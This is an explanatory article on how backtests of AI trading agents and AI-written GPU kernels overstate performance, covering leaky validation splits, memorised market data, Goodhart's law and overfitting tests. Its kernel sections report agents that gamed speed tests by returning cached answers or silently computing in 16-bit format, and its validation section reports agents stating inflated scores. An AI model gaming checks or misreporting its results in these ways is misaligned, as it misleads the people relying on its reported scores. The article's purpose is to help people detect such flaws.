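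Published agents have shown similar gaps. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models act as analysts and traders, on five stocks over one year. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. One year of data is too little to reliably distinguish either ratio from zero, but the difference between them is more informative because both come from the same portfolio. Wang found that a language model's ratings of headlines had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns, even with correct publication times. But 82% of the top-rated stocks were new each day, so a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

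### Validation days drawn at random

Researchers who train a forecasting model usually set aside some days, called validation data, to check it. Choosing validation data at random works well in many fields, but with market data it can leak the answers, because neighbouring days are nearly identical.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) describes AI agents making this mistake. The three researchers work at Everesteer, which runs a platform where agents build models to forecast futures prices. They gave four versions of Anthropic's Claude ten prompts, ranging from a full specification of the model to "train a model which scores high", and repeated each combination five times. The data concealed asset names and dates. Each agent reported a score from its own validation data, measured as the rank correlation between forecasts and results.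 The researchers then measured the true score on four later years that the agents had no answers for, and it was usually around 0.1.

Of the 28 runs that drew validation days at random, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 above the true one. The scores were too high because the target was based on each asset's return over 20 days. The targets of two successive days therefore share 19 of their 20 daily returns, and their input data are also almost the same. If an agent sets aside a fifth of the days at random, 96% of them have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A flexible model can then do well on a validation day by memorising the answer for the day next to it.

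The 115 runs that validated on a separate stretch of time reported scores very close to the true ones, with a median difference of −0.009. One prompt required a gap between training and validation data, and no run under it overstated its score by more than 0.049. The contrast is large enough that the split is a much more likely cause than luck. The error also depended on the model. On the prompts that left the choice open, Sonnet 5.5 drew random days in 18 of its 35 runs, while Opus 5.5 did so in 5 and Fable 5.1 in none. Some Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak and changed their split.

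The formula from *Introducing the CZAR Loss* roughly converts these correlations into rates of guessing the right sign. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to about 54%, and one of 0.32 to about 60%. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a record of six months of live trading by such agents, lists rules that its researchers adopted after retractions and failed claims of their own. One of these rules bans random splits.

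Luck still affects scores when the days are kept in order. In tests by Bencsik and colleagues, 96% of the valid runs scored below zero in a separate practice period just before the four test years, yet 98% scored above zero in all four test years. An investor who relied on the practice period would have rejected almost every model that went on to do well.

### Models that remember the test period

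A backtest that uses a language model can have look-ahead bias even when the backtester has no bugs. The model's training text includes articles about what markets did and why, up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. If an agent simulates trading in 2021 with a model trained on text from 2023, that text may include reports of which stocks rose. Checking the dates of the agent's inputs cannot reveal this, because the information is in the model itself.

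*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that seem to conflict. One is that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51 to 62% after the cutoff, and the other is that look-ahead had only a modest effect on forecasts from news.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, a language model whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and again in the last two quarters of 2024. Li and colleagues chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts, 13.79% and 13.35%. From the first period to the second, the Sharpe ratio fell least for QuantAgent, by 51.48%, and most for FinCon, by 62.23%.

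Memory may explain part of this fall, but the experiment cannot show how much. A Sharpe ratio from half a year of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents shared a model and a set of stocks, so their results are far from independent. Two periods with the same market return can also differ in how easy good stocks were to pick. Xu and colleagues warn that a fall in performance after the cutoff cannot identify memorisation, because market conditions change at the same time.

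A model's Sharpe ratio can even rise after its cutoff. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) compares 11 language models before and after their cutoffs. Qwen2.5-14B's ratio rose from 0.636 to 0.732, although the model fell from the top three to seventh place. Correcting for what the model remembered cut its pre-cutoff ratio to 0.314, which made its rank about right but moved the ratio further from the post-cutoff result.

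Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that models remember past market data. They asked three leading models 2,000 questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023, such as a stock's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% across question types. In another test, they altered the news, prices and indicators shown to the five agents, and between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent might have good reasons to ignore some of these changes, but one would also expect unchanged predictions from a model that was repeating what it had memorized.

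He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found a "modest" effect from look-ahead in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by then. They forecast each year's returns with the previous year's model, which turned each company's headlines into a list of numbers. A regression then used those numbers to predict the next day's return. Each day, a portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the best forecasts and bet against the tenth with the worst. Its Sharpe ratio from 2008 to July 2023 was 4.80. The same method scored 4.90 with Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on text up to the end of 2023, and the difference was well within chance.

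Both ratios are far above ordinary values. He and colleagues subtract no trading costs, and they assume they can buy at the 4 p.m. close using news that arrived as late as 4 p.m. Since both portfolios share these assumptions, the gap between them can still show the effect of look-ahead. But Llama 3.1 is more than 50 times the size of the main dated model and understands language better, so the gap reflects both comprehension and memory.

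*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of look-ahead by comparing models of the same design and size. A portfolio based on ratings of 61,290 headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the models rating them had seen nothing from the test year, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated them all. For a second family of models, the ratios were 3.37 and 3.52. Look-ahead therefore raised the ratios by about 14% and 4%, and a regression on individual stock returns confirmed the effect. The gain was larger for a weaker version of the second family, whose ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46.

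The two findings are compatible because the models and tasks differ. A small model that rates a day's headlines is unlikely to recall what one of many companies did the next day, while a large model that trades famous stocks for months could remember more. Wang asked several models, without giving them any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the correlation for 2022 was only 0.06.

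An agent may not use what it remembers. Wang ran the same agents with real company names and with the names and dates disguised. Real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, and across all the agents they mainly led to larger stock holdings. The results were different for earnings announcements. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates of an announcement. It correctly predicted the direction of the stock's move 59.2% of the time before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent based on Google's Gemini, given the company's name, gained 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. That gain was the largest of many that Wang measured, so luck may account for some of it.

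### Agents tested without look-ahead

Published results seldom contain enough detail to rule out these faults. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading systems, and none fully documented when its information became available, what the model could have remembered, how it chose its stocks or what trading would have cost. Trading costs were relevant to 14 of the studies, and 7 of those gave no information on them. A poorly documented backtest may still be correct, so the review does not show how many of the results are wrong.

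Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, prevents most of these errors. It covers the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026 up to 11 November. An agent decides after every fifth market close, using only headlines published before then, and its orders fill at the next day's opening price. Each trade costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight price change and an allowance for market impact. Each period can be run with real or disguised names. The benchmark separates results from before and after each model's cutoff, and checks recorded runs for leaks by replacing future data with random data.

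The list of 56 companies is still a present-day list, as the 2020 returns show. Wang dealt with this by comparing each decision with a random choice from the same sector of the list on the same day. Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the return left over after accounting for how much the portfolio followed the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners.

Six models from four companies completed 91 runs, and none had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. The agents' decisions ranked on average at the 54th percentile of random choices, where 50 would mean no skill. A simple trend-following rule gained 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

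A single run could easily have missed a real advantage, since the typical standard error of its alpha was 7.2% a year. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive average alpha for this group is probably very small. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and all made decisions about large American stocks about once a week. A stronger model or a faster strategy could do better.

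## When an extreme score is evidence of a flaw

A backtest report may leave out publication times, trading costs or the rule for choosing stocks, but it always gives a score. If the score is very high, that alone can be a reason to suspect a flaw. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Honest candidates, meaning those whose scores do not depend on a flaw, rarely score above a certain level.
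2. A flaw can easily lift a candidate above that level.
3. A search for high scores keeps the candidates that a flaw helps and discards those that it harms.
4. Therefore, a very high winning score probably depends on a flaw.

Genuine Sharpe ratios above about 2.5 seem rare for strategies that trade about once a day. When a language model proposed a hundred strategies to Gencay's program, the best scored 1.69 in the design window. But a single wrong index in the code can produce a ratio of 21.

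*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics chips (GPUs). In some early runs, the reported speed-up was more than 1,000 times. A kernel could get such a result by computing the answer once and returning the stored copy whenever the test ran it again.

Some bugs lower scores. In *BacktestBench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write backtesting code and compared the results with known answers. In one case, code by Google's Gemini 3 Pro left the first day's return out of the Sharpe ratio and broke the rules by letting the strategy buy and sell on the same day at the end of the test. Those trades lowered the final return. The researchers noticed the error because they were checking accuracy. A search for high scores would have discarded the strategy,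 and nobody would have looked for the bug. People can add to this bias toward bugs that raise scores if they debug only disappointing results.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

How strongly a high score points to a flaw depends on how common flaws are and on how honest and flawed scores are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of candidates are flawed and that honest scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Honest scores would have this spread if true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a five-year backtest added its usual sampling error of about 0.45. Suppose also that flawed scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, which is much larger because flaws vary widely in their effects.

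Write h(s) for the height of the honest curve at score s, and f(s) for the height of the flawed curve. Bayes' rule then gives

P(flaw | s) = 0.05 × f(s) ÷ [0.05 × f(s) + 0.95 × h(s)]

At a score of 3, the curve for flawed candidates is about 170 times as high as the curve for honest ones. Honest candidates outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so the odds that a candidate with this score is flawed are about 170 to 19, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%.

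| Sharpe ratio in the backtest | Chance of a flaw | Chance of a flaw if 1% of honest candidates are exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 90% | 69% |
| 4 | over 99% | 72% |
| 8 | over 99% | 92% |

The chance of a flaw rises from 9% to 90% between scores of 2 and 3 because the honest curve falls steeply there. A score of −2 is suspicious for the same reason, but a search for high scores would never return it.

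The last column assumes that one honest candidate in a hundred comes from an exceptional class of strategies that really are much better than the rest, with a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. This barely changes the chance of a flaw at a score of 2, but cuts it from 90% to about 70% at a score of 3. At high scores, this small class matters more than the other 99% of honest candidates, because almost none of those could have scored so high. An owner therefore needs to know whether such a class exists and whether the candidate could belong to it.

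The Sharpe ratio at which suspicion should begin also depends on how common flaws are and how long the backtest is. If only 1% of candidates were flawed, the chance of a flaw at a score of 3 would be 63% instead of 90%. The length of the backtest matters even more. With one year of data, the sampling error is about 1.0, so the scores of unflawed candidates spread more widely and a score of 3 implies only a 15% chance of a flaw.

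### Impossible scores and unusual scores

When a score is impossible, the owner doesn't need to estimate how common flaws are. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an updated test of how well language models write GPU kernels, and it calculates an upper limit on the score for one task. The kernel has to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of BF16 numbers, which take two bytes each, on an Nvidia H100 chip.

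The ordinary method computes each of the 4,096² entries of the result from 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

operations = 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion

The chip can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result:

data moved = 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 100 million bytes

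At the H100's top memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time. If a test reports a time below 0.138 milliseconds, either the kernel skipped some of the work or the timing left some of it out.

Real kernels also lose time starting up and moving data within the chip, so a time that only just reaches the limit is possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. The lab therefore recommends a closer look even at a kernel with such a time.

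A calculated ceiling can also be wrong. The limit of 0.138 milliseconds depends on the multiplication method as well as the chip. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than the ordinary method. Applied once to this task, his method needs seven half-size matrix multiplications instead of eight, which would lower the arithmetic limit to about 0.121 milliseconds, plus the time for some extra additions.

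*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) calculates limits of this kind automatically for 235 kernel problems. The program uses only the sizes of the arrays, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts that depend on their contents, such as repeated values. When a kernel beats its limit, Lin and colleagues check the kernel for exploits and the limit for mistakes.

They also found that a kernel's speed-up over standard code was a poor guide to how close it was to the hardware limit. A kernel could run ten times as fast as the standard version and still take more than ten times the minimum time. A tenfold speed-up may only mean that the standard code was slow. In matrix multiplication, where the standard code is usually well optimised, the same speed-up would be much more suspicious.

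### Why the Sharpe ratio has no ceiling

No similar calculation gives a highest possible Sharpe ratio, because the ratio divides profit by its variability, which can be as small as one likes. Suppose a strategy knows that an asset will return R tomorrow and can take a position of any size. It can invest k/R, betting on a fall when R is negative. Its profit is then

(k ÷ R) × R = k

every day, whatever the market does. The standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite, even if k is tiny.

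It is easier to find an upper limit for profit. Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, simulated an "omniscient" trader who knew every future price. The trader could buy or sell any number of shares at any moment at the prices on offer, had to reverse each trade after a fixed time, and made only profitable trades. For all American shares in 2008, they estimated a maximum profit of $21 billion when the trader held each position for ten seconds, and at most $21 million for ten milliseconds. No real trader under the same rules could have earned more. They also point out that perfect knowledge can raise a Sharpe ratio without limit, and mention an earlier simulation of an omniscient currency trader whose ratio passed 5,000.

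The omniscient trader is an oracle, a strategy deliberately given future information. The Sharpe ratio has no true ceiling, but an oracle's score can serve as a reference. The tester runs the oracle in the same backtester as the candidate strategy, with the same assets, costs and position-sizing rule. If the candidate scores close to the oracle, it must have predicted the market almost perfectly or used information it should not have had. Gencay's oracle scored 35, and Gencay concludes that a reviewer who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect the strategy's information before crediting its skill.

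A tester can also use the sign-guessing formula from the previous section to work out how much skill a score would require. For one asset traded once a day, a Sharpe ratio of 5 requires predicting the direction correctly on about 69% of days, and a ratio of 10 requires about 83%. If the strategy instead spreads its money over 100 assets with independent profits, a ratio of 10 requires only about 54%, so the same score can be much more believable for one strategy than for another.

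### Genuine surprises

High-frequency trading is the clearest exception to the idea that very high Sharpe ratios come from mistakes. An earlier version of the study by Baron and colleagues examined 85 high-frequency firms that traded S&P 500 futures between August 2010 and August 2012. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, a quarter of the firms exceeded 9.10, and a tenth exceeded 12.68. These figures leave out some costs, such as computer systems and staff, but they come from records of actual trades, so a flawed simulator can't explain the profits.

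Luck doesn't explain the figures either, because firms that did well in one month tended to do well in the next. A firm whose Sharpe ratio was one standard deviation above average would, on average, be about 0.45 to 0.66 standard deviations above it a month later, depending on its type of trading. In a backtest, this persistence would be weaker evidence of skill, since a bug can also raise the score month after month.

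Virtu, a high-frequency trader, reported in its IPO prospectus that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, as Baron and colleagues note. If daily profits were normally distributed, this record would imply a Sharpe ratio of about 50. Trading profits seldom are, so the true figure may have been much lower. Still, a rule that rejected every two-digit Sharpe ratio would reject some real businesses.

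The benefit of making many small trades can be put into numbers. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 independent bets of equal size each day and wins 51% of them. The average gain per bet is 0.02 of the stake, and its standard deviation is about 1, so the square-root rule gives

annual Sharpe ratio ≈ 0.02 × √1,000 × √252 ≈ 10

A small advantage is enough if the firm can use it often. A strategy that decides once a day about a few related stocks can't reach a score of 10 this way, so an owner can check whether a candidate could belong to this exceptional class by counting its independent bets. A strategy that makes enough of them can still be flawed, because its profit per trade is small and a slight error in the assumed price could account for all of it.

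A different kind of surprise came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game.

Move 37 was strange, but it didn't come with an impossible score. Go's rules are also fully defined, so a program can simulate the game exactly, whereas a backtest relies on a guess about how the market would have responded to an order. AlphaGo's estimate of who was winning could have been wrong, but the match tested it against a strong opponent who had no part in the program's training. Strange behaviour is a reason to look more closely at how a candidate earns its score, though in a game with exact rules the behaviour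 may turn out to be a good idea.

New algorithms can pass an even stricter test, one that does not depend on a clock or a simulator. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the formulas and checking that they give the right product, so a bug in the search program would not invalidate it.

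### What a stronger search does

If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. For example, if three strategies have true Sharpe ratios of zero and each is measured over five years with a standard error of 0.45, the highest of the three measured ratios will average about 0.38.

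The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average. For the honest candidates in the worked example, the expected true ratio is

0.5 + 0.56 × (score − 0.5)

where 0.56 is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between strategies. An honest score of 2 implies a true ratio of about 1.3, and an honest score of 3 implies about 1.9. Without flaws, then, a higher score is still better news, though it exaggerates.

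Flaws can reverse this. Suppose flawed strategies have an average true ratio of zero. After accounting for the chance of a flaw, the expected true ratio is about 0.8 at a score of 1 and 1.2 at a score of 2, but only 0.2 at a score of 3. An owner who couldn't investigate further should prefer the candidate that scored 2. Including the exceptional class raises the expected ratio at a score of 3 to about 0.9, still less than at 2.

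A larger search makes high scores more common, and in this example most of them come from flaws. If the search draws candidates independently from the original mixture, without the exceptional class, the chance that the winner is flawed is 5% with one candidate, 31% with ten and 97% with a hundred. The share of flawed candidates stays at 5%, but a larger search gives more of them a chance to win. An evolutionary search can do more harm, because the winners' descendants can fill the population with copies of one exploit.

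This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when this is true. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measured score, G is the true value and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly very large errors become rare.

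If the true value G and the error ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, and has a heavier tail than the true value, this correlation can become negative, so that higher-scoring candidates in the top group tend to be worse. This can happen even when the score is excellent overall. With an overall correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting less than about the top 14% could already do harm. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

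*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold, assuming that the error and the true value are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, this average falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the threshold rises.

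Suppose a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If both are normal with mean zero and equal spread, a score of 10 is most likely to be 5 of each, so a high score usually includes a high true value. If the error has a much heavier tail, the most likely explanation is an error of nearly 10 and an ordinary true value. The worked example uses only normal curves, which have light tails in the mathematical sense, but the flawed curve is six times as wide as the ordinary honest one. Over any range of scores that an owner is likely to see, the extra width has much the same effect as a heavy tail.

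Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. For example, if all of a strategy's trades exploit a flaw in the backtester, none are left to exploit a real advantage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and works out a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is smallest. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value towards zero. The result of selection therefore depends on which candidates have the large errors, as well as on how large the errors can get.

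Stronger search does not always favour exploits. Some flaws have a limited effect, such as a forgotten commission that adds a few tenths to the Sharpe ratio. Suppose that 5% of candidates have such a flaw and that their scores cluster around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance of a flaw is then 59% at a score of 2 but only 1% at 3.5, because the flaw can hardly ever raise a score that far. A larger search would eventually find unflawed candidates that beat all the flawed ones. This holds only if every flaw the search can find has a limited effect. If even one has a large effect, such as a price table that includes tomorrow's returns, stronger search favours exploits again.

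### Ordinary scores

A believable score does not show that there is no flaw. In the worked example, a score of 1 reduces the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 1%, but only because the example assumes that most flaws have large effects. If flawed scores instead had a mean of 1 and the same spread as honest ones, a score of 1 would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to 6.5%. Small leaks of future information can produce such scores, as in the sign-guessing example.

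An ordinary score can also hide a large error. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is −1 and a flaw in the backtest adds 2, the strategy will score 1, about the same as an index fund in a good period. Its owner would have no reason to be suspicious and would lose money in the real market.

GPU kernels can hide flaws in the same way. Lin and colleagues found agents that calculated in a 16-bit number format when the task called for 32 bits, then converted the answers back. Less precise arithmetic can make a kernel faster without bringing it near the hardware limit, so a check for impossible times could miss it. Lin and colleagues therefore also tightened the limits on how far a kernel's answers could differ from the correct ones.

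## Correcting for many attempts, and why this does not reveal a bug

When many strategies are tested, luck alone can make the best one score far above its true value, and finance researchers have formulas to estimate by how much. These formulas assume that the backtester computed every return correctly, so a strategy that trades on tomorrow's prices can easily pass a test based on them. Gencay showed this by planting such a strategy.

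### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Bailey and colleagues illustrate selection luck with a financial adviser who sends out 10,240 letters about a stock, telling half the recipients that it will rise and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser writes only to the 5,120 people who got the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row. They would be impressed if they didn't know about the other letters, even though the adviser can't predict anything.

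A search over strategies does the same thing without dishonesty. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) points out that a researcher who tries 100 variables needs a stricter standard than a t-statistic of 2, because some variables will reach 2 by chance. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, estimate how high the best score will be. Suppose N strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and their measured ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The expected best score is then about s × K(N), where

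K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and e ≈ 2.718. K(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the luckiest of N strategies typically beats the average. It is a weighted average of the level that a single strategy has a 1-in-N chance of exceeding and the higher level that it has a 1-in-2.7N chance of exceeding.

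For 45 strategies the two levels are 2.01 and 2.40, so K(45) = 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. With five years of data, the score of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447. The best of 45 such strategies should therefore score about 2.24 × 0.447 = 1.0, as much as an index fund in a good period.

| Independent trials | K(N) | Best score expected from luck over five years | Years of data that keep it down to 1 |
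|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The lucky score grows slowly, because K(N) is less than √(2 ln N). Increasing the number of trials from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only about 50%.

The scores in a real search may vary by more than sampling error, since the strategies also differ in quality. Researchers therefore usually measure the spread of the scores and use that for s. If 100 trials have a spread of 0.5, the expected best score is 2.53 × 0.5, or about 1.27. The winner's score has to be higher than this to count as evidence of skill.

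A demonstration program by Bailey and colleagues shows the effect by searching unpredictable, computer-generated prices for the best day of the month to trade. In one run, the best variant scored 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on a new set. Over 400 runs, the best variants' scores centred on 0.9 in the search and on zero afterwards. The formula gives an expected best score of about 1.35 for 55,000 independent variants and ten years of data. The measured 0.9 is probably lower because many variants differ by only a day or a percentage point and so earn nearly the same returns, though half of the runs also used other settings.

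An evaluation window solves this problem only if the researcher uses it sparingly. Bailey and colleagues object that holding back data does not account for how many models someone tried. If a researcher tests 40 worthless strategies one after another on the evaluation window, the window becomes part of the search, and about one strategy should reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

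Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best score into a test. It corrects for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record the Sharpe ratio of every strategy tried, and compute the standard deviation s of these ratios.
2. Multiply s by K(N) to get the bar, SR₀.
3. Compute the standard error of the winner's own ratio, SE = √[(1 − γ₃ × SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1) × SR²) ÷ (T − 1)], where T is the number of daily returns, γ₃ is their skewness and γ₄ their kurtosis.
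4. Compute Φ((SR − SR₀) ÷ SE), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The last two steps use daily ratios. If there was only one trial, SR₀ is zero. Gencay requires a result of at least 0.95.

Skewness is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Both affect how far a short record can be trusted. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over 24 months, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. Step 4 with a bar of zero would give 0.982 if the fund's returns were normal, but it gives 0.913 with their actual skewness and kurtosis. The Sharpe ratio is the same in both calculations, and the second result is lower because rare large losses make that ratio less certain.

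A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly at the bar would score lower than this one 95% of the time. People tend to misread it as a 95% probability that the true ratio is above the bar, but the calculation, unlike Bayes' rule, does not include how common good strategies or flaws are.

The test also needs a complete record of the search. *QuantCortex* (2026), a paper on auditing backtests, reports only uncorrected scores and intervals where the history of trials is incomplete. A complete record can make the test very hard to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies, and its test period had only 139 days. As a result, one strategy needed a daily score of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, to pass. That was far above the score of any strategy in the study, and even a good strategy would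 almost certainly have failed.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second test measures whether winning in one part of the data predicts doing well in another. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate how often the winner of a search would fall into the bottom half of the candidates on other data. Gencay computes it as follows:

1. Put the daily returns of all candidates into a table, with a row for each day and a column for each candidate.
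2. Cut the days into 16 blocks.
3. Treat eight of the blocks as a mock design window and the other eight as a mock evaluation window. There are 12,870 ways to choose them.
4. For each choice, find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio in the mock design window, and write down its rank ω in the mock evaluation window, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
5. Compute λ = ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)), which is zero or less when the winner is at or below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which λ ≤ 0.

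Bailey and colleagues call this method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. For independent strategies with no skill, the result averages about 0.5, because the winner of one half is equally likely to be above or below the median in the other. A result near zero means the winner's rank is stable, but the winner may still lose money, since the best of a hundred losing strategies can keep its rank.

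### A search by a language model

Gencay applied both tests to the hundred strategies proposed by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One proposal was invalid, and a few comparison strategies brought the total to 102 trials. The winning strategy bet against recent price moves, using trading volume and an indicator of recent gains and losses, and re-ranked its stocks monthly.

This strategy scored 1.69 in the design window, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The bar was 1.21, which implies a spread of about 0.48 among the 102 scores. For returns that are close to normal, the last two steps of the test reduce to

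Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5) = Φ(1.07) = 0.86

and this agrees with the deflated value that Gencay reports. The strategy would have needed a score of about 1.95 to reach 0.95.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 in the evaluation window. The strategy gained 4.7% in four years, while the equal holding gained 40.8%. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the true ratio was almost certainly below 1.69, though four years are too few to show that the strategy has no value.

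The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01 because most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even though its profits mostly disappeared. The measure worked better in a smaller search over 39 exchange-traded funds. It was 0.80 before anyone had looked at the evaluation window, and the winner's score then fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

A deflated value of 0.86 counts against the strategy less than it may seem to. If 102 independent, worthless strategies had the same spread of scores, the best would reach 1.69 only about 2% of the time. The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter than a more direct test of whether luck could explain the score, because it requires evidence that the winner's true ratio exceeds 1.21.

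The verdict also depends on how one counts trials. The valid proposals used only 22 distinct combinations of features, the quantities from which a strategy computes its signal. If Gencay had counted 22 trials with the same spread, the bar would have been about 0.93 and the deflated value just over 0.95, which is a pass. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes a grading system that makes a similar correction by estimating the number of independent trials from how similar their settings were. Gencay kept the full count because it was more cautious, and the later results support that choice here.

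### The planted oracle

Gencay ran the oracle, which received tomorrow's return as a feature, alongside honest strategies on the same stocks with the same costs.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design window | Sharpe ratio, evaluation window | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| All stocks in equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
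| Random holdings | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Trend-following | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The oracle got the highest possible deflated value, and Gencay reports that it also passed the test for backtest overfitting. Its score then rose in the evaluation window, where one would expect a lucky strategy's score to fall.

The oracle passed each test for a slightly different reason. It passed the deflated Sharpe ratio because that test compares the score with what luck could produce. If tr  ial scores had a spread of 0.5, a search would need more than 10^1000 trials before the expected best score reached 34.7. The calculation uses the size, shape and length of the return series and the record of other trials. None of these inputs shows whether an investor could have known the information behind the trades at the time.

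The probability of backtest overfitting depends on whether the strategy that ranks first on half of the data keeps its rank on the other half. A strategy that receives the next day's return should rank first on any eight of the sixteen blocks of days and on the remaining eight, so the probability is zero. Testing on the evaluation window doesn't reveal the bug either, because the program supplies the next day's return in both the design and evaluation windows.

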